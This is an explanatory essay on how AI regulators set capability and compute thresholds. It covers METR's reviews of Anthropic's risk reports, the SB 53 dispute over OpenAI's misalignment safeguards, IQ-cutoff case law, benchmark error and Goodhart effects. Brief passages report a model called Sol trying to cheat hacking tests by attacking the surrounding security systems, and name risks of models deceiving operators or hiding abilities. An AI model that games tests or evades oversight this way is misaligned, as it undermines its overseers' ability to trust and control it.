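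### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

One of Anthropic's thresholds describes the company's pace of progress, so no test of a single model can show whether it has been met. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

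In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports, however, that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called that figure more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, the evaluation organisation, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

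METR then made its own estimate using Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the results. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

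So this level depends on a composite score, although it seems to rest on judgement, and distances on such a score are hard to measure. To say that progress has doubled, METR must assume that a point gained in 2026 represents as much capability as a point gained in 2024. Brinsa reports that the wide range came from varying the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The comparison period also matters, because if Anthropic improved unusually slowly before late 2025, a return to the industry's normal pace would look like an acceleration.

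In early November Anthropic stated in its filing for a public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

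Anthropic thus accepted the level without accepting that anyone had measured a doubling. It is reasonable to act on an expectation, because safeguards take time to build. But nobody can check an expectation by testing an existing model, and two honest companies with the same data could expect different things. The audience also matters, because faster research is a warning to regulators but good news to many investors.

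### What METR could check

In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found that the evidence in the company's February report did not establish this. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff, with questions too coarse to reveal much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

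In October METR reviewed a different section of Anthropic's August report, on misalignment, the danger that models act against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

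For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and holding about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but were also very unsure of that figure.

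Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could tell readers that a redaction mattered but could not show them the redacted material, and it admitted that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, agreed with many of the report's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Congress should subpoena the full report.

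The public evidence supports "faster" much better than "twice as fast", since every version of the benchmark analysis shows some acceleration but several show much less than a doubling. The claim of a doubling rests on documents that only METR and Anthropic have seen. METR's judgement is still some evidence, because it had good access and published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

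METR repeatedly accepted Anthropic's risk ratings but rejected much of the argument for them. A regulator who asked only whether an outside reviewer agreed with the ratings would have missed this. Even if a company's weak reasoning gives the right answer for one model, it may give the wrong answer for the next.

### When a company's level becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53, which makes large developers follow the frameworks they publish, does not define "High" or "Critical". A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer therefore breaks the law if it breaks a promise about a level in its own framework, but the law does not require it to make that promise.

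A dispute about this arose in February 2026, soon after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its framework required for a model rated High for cybersecurity. These safeguards address risks such as a model deceiving its operators or hiding its abilities. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability came with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal unaided for a long time. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but it had no definitive test for it and relied on proxies. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

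Both sides accepted the rating but disagreed about what it required. OpenAI's answer depended on long-range autonomy, which the company had listed in 2025 among the areas where it was still developing threat models and tests. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. It also complained that the framework was not much of a commitment because it said so little about how sure the company had to be. A court deciding such a case would have to work out what a company meant by its own rule, relying mainly on the company's testimony.

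Laws of this kind can also discourage precision. If a developer promises a specific safeguard at a specific capability level, the attorney general can enforce that promise, so the developer's lawyers may prefer vaguer wording next time. A state can avoid this by writing the threshold itself, which fits Koessler and colleagues' view that regulators are the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable. The state would then need enough expertise to write a good threshold and keep it up to date.

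### Levels weighed against numbers

A capability level set by judgement can reflect a dangerous skill that an operation count or a general index would miss, such as Astra's ability to break out of a browser. METR's time horizons come closer to capturing such skills, but they cover software tasks in general.

Even so, a capability level does not measure risk. OpenAI gave both Sol and Astra nearly impossible hacking tasks in a simulated environment, where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, which OpenAI rated High, tried to cheat in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra, which it rated at the higher level, Critical, never did. OpenAI ran these tests without its product safeguards, so they do not show how either model behaves for customers, but they do show that a model with a lower capability level may be more likely to misuse its skills.

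Levels are also harder to check than training compute, which engineers can roughly agree on. Two panels of security experts could look at the same trials and disagree about whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems. The problem grows as models improve and tests stop distinguishing between them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's document, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had reached their ceiling, so the company kept its "low" rating with less conviction than before.

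Unlike a compute threshold, capability levels set by companies also don't treat developers equally. Two developers may have different duties even if their models are equally capable, because each company writes its own definitions and decides when its model meets them. The company has a commercial interest in that decision, whereas a school psychologist giving an IQ test usually had none in the result.

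That interest makes a company more believable when it says its model has reached a threshold than when it says the model hasn't. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and it estimates that monitoring now adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work. It had little reason to rate Astra "Critical" falsely, even if the rating also advertises a powerful model. A company that places its model below a threshold avoids the delay and expense. A legislator could therefore impose duties as soon as a company says its model has reached the threshold, and require outside reviewers to examine the evidence when the developer of a leading model says it hasn't.

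## Setting the cutoff and allowing for measurement error

Whichever quantity a regulator chooses, some models will score so close to the cutoff that a slightly different test would put them on the other side. American courts have faced this problem since 2002, because a few points on an IQ test can decide whether a state may execute a prisoner.

### How the courts treat an IQ score near 70

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that executing a person with an intellectual disability is cruel and unusual punishment. The justices reasoned that such people are less blameworthy, less likely to be deterred by the threat of execution, and more likely to make false confessions. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) explains that the Court referred to clinical definitions with three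 parts: intellectual functioning well below average, serious difficulty with everyday skills, and onset before the age of 18. The Court left the states to decide how to identify who qualified.

Florida's statute set the cutoff for the first part at two standard deviations below the average score on a standard intelligence test. The average IQ is 100 and the standard deviation, which describes how widely scores spread, is about 15 points, so the cutoff is about 70. The legislature's staff wrote in 2001 that the bill contained no set IQ level and that the cutoff could be as high as 75. Florida's Supreme Court later read the statute as setting a strict cutoff, so a prisoner who had scored 71 could not present any other evidence of disability.

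Florida sentenced Freddie Lee Hall to death for his part in a 1978 murder. His teachers had repeatedly identified him as intellectually disabled, and a sentencing court found substantial evidence that he had been disabled all his life. He had nine IQ evaluations over 40 years, with scores from 60 to 80. The court excluded the two scores below 70 for evidentiary reasons, which left 71 as the lowest, and Florida refused to consider any other evidence of his disability.

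In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court found this rule unconstitutional by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that Florida had treated the score as conclusive when experts would look at other evidence, and had ignored the test's imprecision. A person's result can change with their health, practice, the examiner's manner or a few lucky guesses. Psychologists therefore read a score of 71 as a range from about 66 to 76. When the range reaches 70, a prisoner must be able to present evidence about his schooling, his upbringing and how he copes with daily life. "Intellectual disability is a condition, not a number," Kennedy wrote. The Court did not decide whether Hall had the condition.

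The ruling stopped states from treating a score just above 70 as final, but it did not abolish fixed cutoffs. Hall's lawyers did not challenge states that used a strict cutoff of 75, so a prisoner who scores 76 may be in the position that Hall was in with 71. Any allowance for error has a cutoff too. But people who score within the margin of error now get a hearing, and only those well outside it lose that chance.

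Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, objected that Kennedy had taken a five-point allowance from manuals that give the standard error as three to five points. The *standard error of measurement* is the typical distance between an observed score and the score that error-free testing would give. For Hall's latest test it was 2.16 points, so a five-point allowance was more than two standard errors. Alito was right that a rule should use the standard error of the test in question.

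Alito also thought the ruling undermined the burden of proof. A state may require a prisoner to prove that he probably has a disability. On a test with a standard error of 2, Alito calculated, a prisoner who scores 72 has about a 17 per cent chance of a true score of 70 or below, and one who scores 74 has about a 2.5 per cent chance. Neither figure is close to 50 per cent. However, Kennedy used the range to decide whether a court must hear more evidence, and the prisoner still has to prove his case at the hearing.

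Three years later, in *Moore v. Texas*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to Bobby James Moore. A lower court had credited six of his scores, which averaged 70.66. A higher Texas court threw out five of his seven scores as unreliable and kept a 74 and a 78. The range for the 74 ran from 69 to 79, but the Texas judges disregarded the lower end because Moore had probably made little effort and may have been depressed. The Supreme Court replied that other sources of imprecision cannot narrow the test's own margin of error. Poor effort does suggest that a person's true score is higher than the one recorded, but nobody had measured by how much.

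### Where the margin of error comes from

Psychologists assume that an observed score is the sum of a true score and a random error. If the two are unrelated, the variance of people's observed scores (the square of the standard deviation) is the variance of their true scores plus the variance of the errors. *Reliability* is the share of the total that comes from true scores. A test with a reliability of 0.97 therefore owes 3 per cent of its variance to error, and taking the square root converts that share back into points:

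standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

For an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.97, the standard error of measurement is 15 × √0.03, or 2.6 points. About 95 per cent of normally distributed errors are within 1.96 standard errors of zero, so the margin is about 5 points either side. A small drop in reliability, to 0.90, would widen the margin to about 9 points, and a true score of 70 would then be within the margin around an observed score of 79.

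The phrase "true score" can mislead. It means the average result a person would get over a very long run of independent tests, so it describes how they perform on that kind of test. In his later opinion in the *Hamm* case, Alito noted that IQ scales are mathematical constructs and that no "real" IQ exists apart from this average. Allowing for error accounts for noise but doesn't prevent reification, because a court could read every score as a range and still believe that intelligence is a single quantity somewhere within that range.

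### Combining several scores

Joseph Clifton Smith, whom Alabama sentenced to death for a murder in 1997, scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 on five IQ tests. A federal court called it a close case, considered how he had coped at school and in daily life, and found that he had an intellectual disability. Alabama appealed, and the Supreme Court agreed to decide how judges should consider several scores together.

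The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) in May without answering the question. The dismissal leaves the finding in place and spares Smith from execution, as the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court decision on death row IQ case will spare prisoner's life* (2026) reports. The Court did not announce the vote, but The New Republic infers from the separate opinions that four justices dissented.

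Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who supported the dismissal, pointed out that even the parties agreed no single method was required. Alabama suggested the median, the average, a composite score, the overlap between the error ranges, or the highest score. The three experts who testified had looked at all the scores alongside other evidence and made a clinical judgement, without using any of these methods.

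Alito replied that without clear rules, a prisoner's life would depend on which expert a judge believed. He attacked an earlier ruling in the case for relying on the bottom of the range around Smith's lowest score, an approach under which one score of 71 could outweigh eleven much higher ones. The appeals court had since disowned that approach, but Alito thought the court's reasoning was still unsound. He would have let courts use a composite score, the median, or an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster.

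A composite would not have made Smith's case much easier to decide, because the outcome could depend on a small difference in how strongly the tests are assumed to correlate. His scores average 74.6 and their median is 74. A composite converts his total to the IQ scale, and the result is below his average because scoring low on five tests is rarer than scoring low on one. If each pair of tests correlates at 0.90 and all disagreement between them is error, the composite is about 73.5, with a 95 per cent range from 69 to 78, and the court would have to hear more evidence. If the tests correlate at 0.95 instead, the composite is about 74.1, with a range from 71 to 77, and under Alito's approach a court could reject the claim on the scores alone.

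An AI regulator will face this problem more often, because testers can run a model as many times as they like. Alito argued that higher IQ scores deserve more weight, since many things can make people score below their ability and very little can make them score above it. Sotomayor cited experts who disagree. Alito's argument is stronger for AI models, since a bad prompt can hide an ability but rarely creates one, though leaked answers and lucky guesses can inflate a score. Always taking the highest score also overstates ability, because the highest of five equally reliable scores will, on average, be more than one standard error too high.

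### The margin around a score of 0.99

Hobbhahn and colleagues give no margin of error for the Joint Research Centre's composite score, the weighted sum of four benchmark results. A reader can estimate one from the number of questions in each benchmark. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample of those that testers might have asked, the standard error of its result is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Multiplying this by the benchmark's weight gives the error that the benchmark adds to the composite score.

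For OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose score of 0.99 is the example cutoff, the figures are as follows.

| Benchmark | Questions | Result | Standard error | Weight | Error in composite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 73.5% | 0.4 points | 2.60 | 0.010 |
| GPQA-diamond | 198 | 43.9% | 3.5 points | 3.27 | 0.115 |
| MATH-level-5 | 1,324 | 47.6% | 1.4 points | 2.30 | 0.032 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 90.2% | 2.3 points | 1.98 | 0.046 |

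Independent errors partly cancel, so we add their squares and take the square root:

√(0.010² + 0.115² + 0.032² + 0.046²) ≈ 0.13

The 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.25, so the band around the cutoff runs from 0.74 to 1.24. It includes Qwen2.5-72B (1.11), Mistral Large (0.94) and GPT-4o-mini (0.80), and Amazon's Nova Pro is at its lower edge. GPQA-diamond has about a quarter of the influence on the score but causes about 80 per cent of the squared error, because it has so few questions. Four more correct answers on that test would have raised Mistral Large above the cutoff.

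This error matters because the European Commission wants to know whether a model has high-impact capabilities, and those 198 questions are a small sample of what it might have asked. A regulator interested only in those questions could ignore the error, since each model's result on them is known. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend averaging three runs of most of the tests. This smooths out variation in a model's answers from one run to the next, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from using only 198 questions.

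The small sample also affects their plan to save money by ending the assessment early. After the first test, a model would have to reach 40 per cent on GPQA-diamond and 45 per cent on MATH-level-5 to be tested further. Even GPT-4o, whose score defines the cutoff, would have about a 13 per cent chance of scoring below 40 per cent on a fresh set of 198 similar questions.

If the legal standard is "at least as good as GPT-4o", the measurement error in GPT-4o's score matters too. If each model answered a separate set of questions, the 95 per cent margin for the difference would be about 0.36. Giving both models the same questions narrows that margin, because an unusually hard set lowers both results. On GPQA-diamond, GPT-4o answered 87 questions correctly and Qwen2.5-72B answered 89. With separate sets, the standard error of the gap would be 5 percentage points. On a shared set, only the questions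 that one model got right and the other got wrong affect the gap. If there were 40 such questions, the standard error would fall to 3.2 points. A regulator should therefore ask companies for their results on each question.

The cutoff's position also affects how many doubtful cases there are. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest placing it between the weakest model that counts as most advanced and the strongest that does not. In their table, the widest gap near the top is between Gemini 1.5 Flash at 1.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.78. A cutoff of 1.56 would be about 1.7 standard errors from each, so neither would have much more than a 4 per cent chance of being on the wrong side. This is a good administrative reason to choose 1.56, but the gap only reflects which models companies had released by early 2025, and the next release might fall in the middle of it. An official who treated the gap as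 a natural boundary between ordinary and advanced models would be reifying it.

### Errors that more questions would not fix

Sampling error is the easiest kind of error to calculate, but other kinds can be larger. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which kept running out of tokens, scored −2.66 in the same table, against 1.83 for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-R1 got 7 per cent on GPQA-diamond, where random guessing among the four options would get about 25 per cent.

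In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 71.5 per cent on GPQA-diamond and 84 per cent on MMLU-Pro. If we use those figures and assume that R1 did only as well as V3 on the other two tests, its composite score is about 2.5, which would place it third of the 33 models. The token limit may therefore have lowered its score by about five points, or forty times the standard error from sampling. This is a rough estimate because DeepSeek's test conditions were different, but no reasonable correction would leave R1 near the bottom.

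Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, scored below 3 per cent on three of the tests and 80.5 per cent on the fourth. Hobbhahn and colleagues do not explain this result, but they warn that the table may contain more special cases. They chose fixed instructions so that every company would test in the same way. However, a token limit that suits a model with short answers can ruin the score of one that reasons at length. When Terman compared soldiers' scores with normal and double time, their ranking hardly changed. A regulator cannot assume the same of AI models and should compare their scores under normal and higher token limits.

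Even a test that works properly can give very different results for the same model, depending on how it is run. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 68.0 per cent on GPQA-diamond when it answered directly and 78.2 per cent when it could reason at length first. It scored 84.8 per cent when it also produced many answers and a scoring system chose among them. The difference between the lowest and highest results would change the composite score by 0.55, more than twice the 95 per cent margin from sampling.

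Tools matter most in tests of longer work, such as repairing software. For these tests, Hobbhahn and colleagues would give each model a command line, a way to run Python and a code editor. They do not ask for the best possible set-up, because the method only compares models with one another. That is reasonable if a poor set-up holds all models back equally, but R1's result shows that it may hold some back more than others.

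Wrong answer keys cause a different error, which repeating the test would not remove. Kennedy made the same point about IQ tests that examiners administer in a consistently flawed way. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that some GPQA-diamond questions may be unanswerable or wrongly marked. If ten of the 198 keys were wrong, a model that knew every answer would score 95 per cent and lose about 0.17 from its composite score. A weaker model would lose less because it would have missed some of those questions anyway. Wrong keys therefore make the strongest models look closer to the rest than they are.

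Hobbhahn and colleagues tested their ranking by adding random errors. They described even the smallest errors, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, as big, but sampling alone gives GPQA-diamond a larger error. A ranking of all 33 models can also be very stable overall while the few models near the cutoff cross it, which changes whether a legal trigger applies to them.

### What each mistake costs

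A margin of error shows which cases are doubtful, but a regulator also needs to know which mistake is worse. Suppose that wrongly including a model costs its developer €1 million in extra tests, and that wrongly excluding one costs the public €9 million on average. If the chance that a model is truly above the cutoff is *p*, leaving it out has an expected cost of 9*p* and including it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 10 per cent. In general, the regulator should include a model when

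*p* > cost of wrong inclusion ÷ (cost of wrong inclusion + cost of wrong exclusion)

If the standard error is 0.13 and the regulator has no other information about a model, a model that scores about 0.83 has a 10 per cent chance of truly being above 0.99. The trigger should rise as the duty becomes more expensive, as these invented figures show.

| Duty | Cost of wrong inclusion | Cost of wrong exclusion | Include if *p* is above | Trigger |
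|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report and further tests | €1 million | €9 million | 10% | 0.83 |
| Costly safeguards | €9 million | €9 million | 50% | 0.99 |
| Long delay before release | €27 million | €9 million | 75% | 1.08 |

Mistral Large has about a 35 per cent chance of having a true score above 0.99, so it would have to file the report but would be exempt from the heavier duties. GPT-4o-mini, with about a 6 per cent chance, would be exempt from all three duties. One measurement can therefore support several triggers. A legislature that attaches every duty to the same number will set it too high for the light duties or too low for the heavy ones.

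The same arithmetic helps answer Alito. A state that grants a hearing on a 2.5 per cent chance is acting as if wrongly refusing a hearing were 39 times as bad as holding an unnecessary one. That ratio seems modest when a wrong refusal may lead to an unlawful execution. His demand for a chance of more than 50 per cent treats the two mistakes as equally bad, which is easier to defend for the final decision than for the decision to hear evidence.

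A weakness of the calculation is that it treats every wrong exclusion as equally harmful. A model with a true score of 1.00 is hardly more dangerous than one with 0.98, so confusing the two does little damage, but mistaking a model with a true score of 2.5 for one with −2.66 could do a great deal. A regulator with a limited budget should therefore spend it first on finding failed tests, and then on narrowing the margin around the cutoff.

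### What a rule can do with doubtful cases

The simplest response to a score inside the band is to test the model again with new questions. Halving a sampling error takes four times as many questions. If GPQA-diamond had 792 questions instead of 198, the standard error of the composite score would fall from 0.13 to about 0.08, and the band would run from 0.83 to 1.15. GPT-4o-mini would then be clearly below the band, but Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral Large would still be inside it, and some cases will remain doubtful after any reasonable amount of testing.

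For those, a rule can impose the light duties at once and make the heavy ones depend on other evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic already do something similar when they apply stronger safeguards because they cannot rule out a dangerous capability. The other evidence should show what the model can do in practice, such as whether it can break into a realistic computer network. The ruling in Hall's case similarly required evidence about his daily life. Alito warned that judgements about everyday skills are subjective and would lead to inconsistent decisions. A regulator can reduce that risk by listing the acceptable evidence in advance and publishing its reasons in each case.

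The rule should also state, before anyone has seen a result, how many runs count and how to combine them. Alabama proposed its methods only after Smith's scores were known, when each side could work out which ones would help it. An average of a fixed number of runs is a sensible default for a model whose tests worked properly. If testers used several set-ups, the regulator should take the average from the best-performing one, since the aim is to find out what the model can do. It should then confirm that average on fresh questions, because the highest of several noisy results tends to be too high.

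Finally, a rule needs a way to declare a test void. Testers should report how often the model ran out of tokens, failed to give an answer or gave one that the marking software could not read. If a model scores well below chance, or far below the model it was built from, testers should run a new test with a different set-up. Under such a rule, R1's 7 per cent would not have gone into the table as a measure of its ability.

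## Predicting how developers will respond to the cutoff

A token limit or an unlucky set of questions can put a model on the wrong side of a cutoff by accident. Once legal duties depend on the cutoff, developers also have a reason to aim for one side of it.

Social scientists described this problem in the 1970s. Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984) examines Britain's unhappy experience with an approach to monetary policy adopted in 1971. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) quotes his conclusion, now known as Goodhart's law, that a statistical pattern usually breaks down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

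The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim at about the same time. The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In Texarkana, for example, a school programme paid contractors for gains in their pupils' test scores, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. The scores stopped showing what the children knew, as Goodhart's law predicts. The teaching also got worse, which is the additional harm Campbell described.

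Goodhart's law predicts that training compute will become a poorer guide to an AI model's ability once regulators use it to trigger legal duties. Campbell's law predicts that the trigger will also change how companies build models, perhaps by pushing them towards methods whose compute isn't counted.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four effects, which often occur together.

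*Selection on noise* can occur without dishonesty. A high score usually reflects some luck as well as ability, so the top-scoring models tend to be a little worse than they look. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drafting basketball players by height alone, and considers it the easiest of the four to correct, since a statistician can lower the estimate to allow for luck. This correction works if very large errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when they are common enough, the highest scores can be negatively correlated with the goal. A leaked answer key can cause an error large enough to lift a mediocre model above better ones.

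*Breakdown at extremes* happens when a relationship holds for ordinary values but fails beyond them. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its designers planned for, so the damage is worse than the reading indicates. Similarly, two models that score 97 and 98 per cent on a benchmark may differ far more in ability than two that score 47 and 48.

A teacher who raises pupils' marks and expects them to know more is *acting on the proxy instead of the cause*. Limiting compute in order to limit ability could be a similar mistake. Compute and ability rise together partly because rich companies can afford both chips and good researchers. If a government made such a company use fewer operations, its researchers might still find another way to build an equally capable model.

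*Deliberate manipulation* requires someone whose goals differ from the regulator's. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. AI developers are similarly tempted whenever changing the number costs less than complying with the duty.

### A firm planning 1.2 × 10^25 operations

Duties that begin all at once encourage *bunching*, a cluster of cases just on the better side of a cutoff. A developer that goes slightly over the EU's compute threshold takes on every duty for models with systemic risk. A higher rate of income tax, by comparison, normally applies only to income above the threshold, so earning slightly more does not leave a person worse off. Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found unusually many firms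 just below that size and unusually few just above it.

Suppose a firm plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations. It can stay under the threshold by cutting compute by about 17 per cent. To estimate how much worse the model would be, we can use a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted to several hundred training runs in 2022:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

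N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text. If the firm divides its compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the loss rises from 1.841 to 1.845, or about 0.2 per cent. If better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, the estimate used earlier for how compute thresholds weaken, the firm could make up the difference by waiting about ten weeks.

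The cut also saves the firm $2.8 million, assuming each chip-hour costs $2. An H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the firm needs 1.4 million fewer chip-hours.

The cost of compliance is harder to estimate. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) counts 16 safety and security commitments in the third draft of the EU's code of practice, including a formal framework for assessing and reducing risk, but does not estimate their cost. If complying costs $3 million, the firm gains $5.8 million by staying below the line. It would cross the line only if it expected the slightly weaker model to reduce its revenue by more than that. For a firm earning $50 million from the model, $5.8 million is about 12 per cent of revenue, but for one earning $5 billion it is about 0.1 per cent.

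We should therefore expect bunching mainly among smaller developers whose plans are only slightly above the threshold. To get under it, a firm planning to use 3 × 10^25 operations would have to give up two-thirds of its compute, which is equivalent to losing about 14 months of algorithmic progress at the same rate.

This bunching does little harm. The firm builds a model the law would have exempted anyway, and the public loses oversight of one that would have been barely more capable. More harm is done if the firm keeps the capability and moves the computing operations to where the law does not count them. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a frontier model below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model (subject in the EU to the one-third rule for modified models), reuse parts of other models,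 expand a model it already has, or give the finished model more computing time to answer.

A developer might not even need to change its model to stay below the cutoff. The two permitted ways of estimating compute differed by 16 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B. With that gap, a training run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations by one method is 0.95 × 10^25 by the other, and the developer can choose the method that gives the lower figure.

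### Looking for bunching

A researcher looking for bunching would plot the number of models at each level of compute and check for a pile-up just below 10^25 and a gap just above. The pattern should be absent in models trained before EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, and weaker in models that companies do not sell in Europe. No published study appears to have found bunching among AI models, or to have tested for it properly.

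Public data are too rough to show whether developers are bunching just below the cutoff. Epoch AI identified 33 models at or above 10^25 operations and put six of them between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, where bunching should leave a gap. But some of those six came out before the Act could have influenced them, and Epoch AI assumed a value of 1.0 × 10^25 for one of them after calculating 0.84 × 10^25. It believed another 22 models were below the cutoff but could not rule out that they were above it.

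When a company publishes no details, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark results, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model trained with 0.95 × 10^25 operations could easily appear at 0.4 or 2.1 × 10^25, which would hide a 17 per cent cut. Epoch AI also warns that its data are more likely to omit models with less compute, so part of any cluster below the cutoff may be missing.

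A European Commission spokesperson told Out-Law, a legal news service, that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold. This suggests that most leading developers are not avoiding it, but it is weak evidence about firms near it. The Commission could find out more than outside researchers can. Companies notify it of their compute totals only when they are above the threshold, but the Act also requires developers of general-purpose models below it to record their training compute and provide the figure on request. If the Commission asked for every total above, say, 3 × 10^24, it could compare the totals below the threshold with those above it.

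### The chips Nvidia designed for China

The AI industry's best-documented case of designing a product around a regulatory threshold involves chips. In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a total processing performance of at least 4,800. Total processing performance is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's A100 exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second and had a total processing performance of 312 × 16, or 4,992, so it narrowly met both limits and needed a licence.

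Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same computing speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It also made the H800, a similar version of its faster H100. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this was legal, and that BIS believed the new chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". According to Quartz, DeepSeek trained its models on H800s.

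In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange limit and added a limit on performance density, which is a chip's total performance divided by its area in square millimetres. Export Compliance Daily reports that the density limit was meant to stop companies from buying many small chips that together matched a restricted one. A chip now needed a licence if its total performance was at least 4,800, the old threshold, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more. Exporters also had to notify BIS before selling certain chips just below these limits, which were those with a total performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a total performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

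Reports of three more Nvidia chips for China appeared within weeks. *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed* (Tom's Hardware) gives their specifications, and each was just under one of the notification limits.

| Chip | Total performance | Performance density | Limit it came just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Total performance of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.13 | Density of 3.2 |
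| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | Total performance of 1,600 |

BIS had created a band below its main cutoff to catch chips designed to avoid that cutoff, but Nvidia designed the H20 to fall outside the band as well. The H20 also exchanged data with other chips at 900 gigabytes a second, as fast as the H100, because BIS no longer restricted chips based on that speed.

The second rule still achieved more than the first. The A800 exchanged data a third more slowly than the A100 but computed just as fast. The H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's total performance, which makes it much worse for large training runs. But SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated that one of the new chips was over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at *inference*, which means running a finished model. Inference depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, which the rule did not limit. The think tank IFP points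 out that officials wrote the controls before inference became important to developing advanced models.

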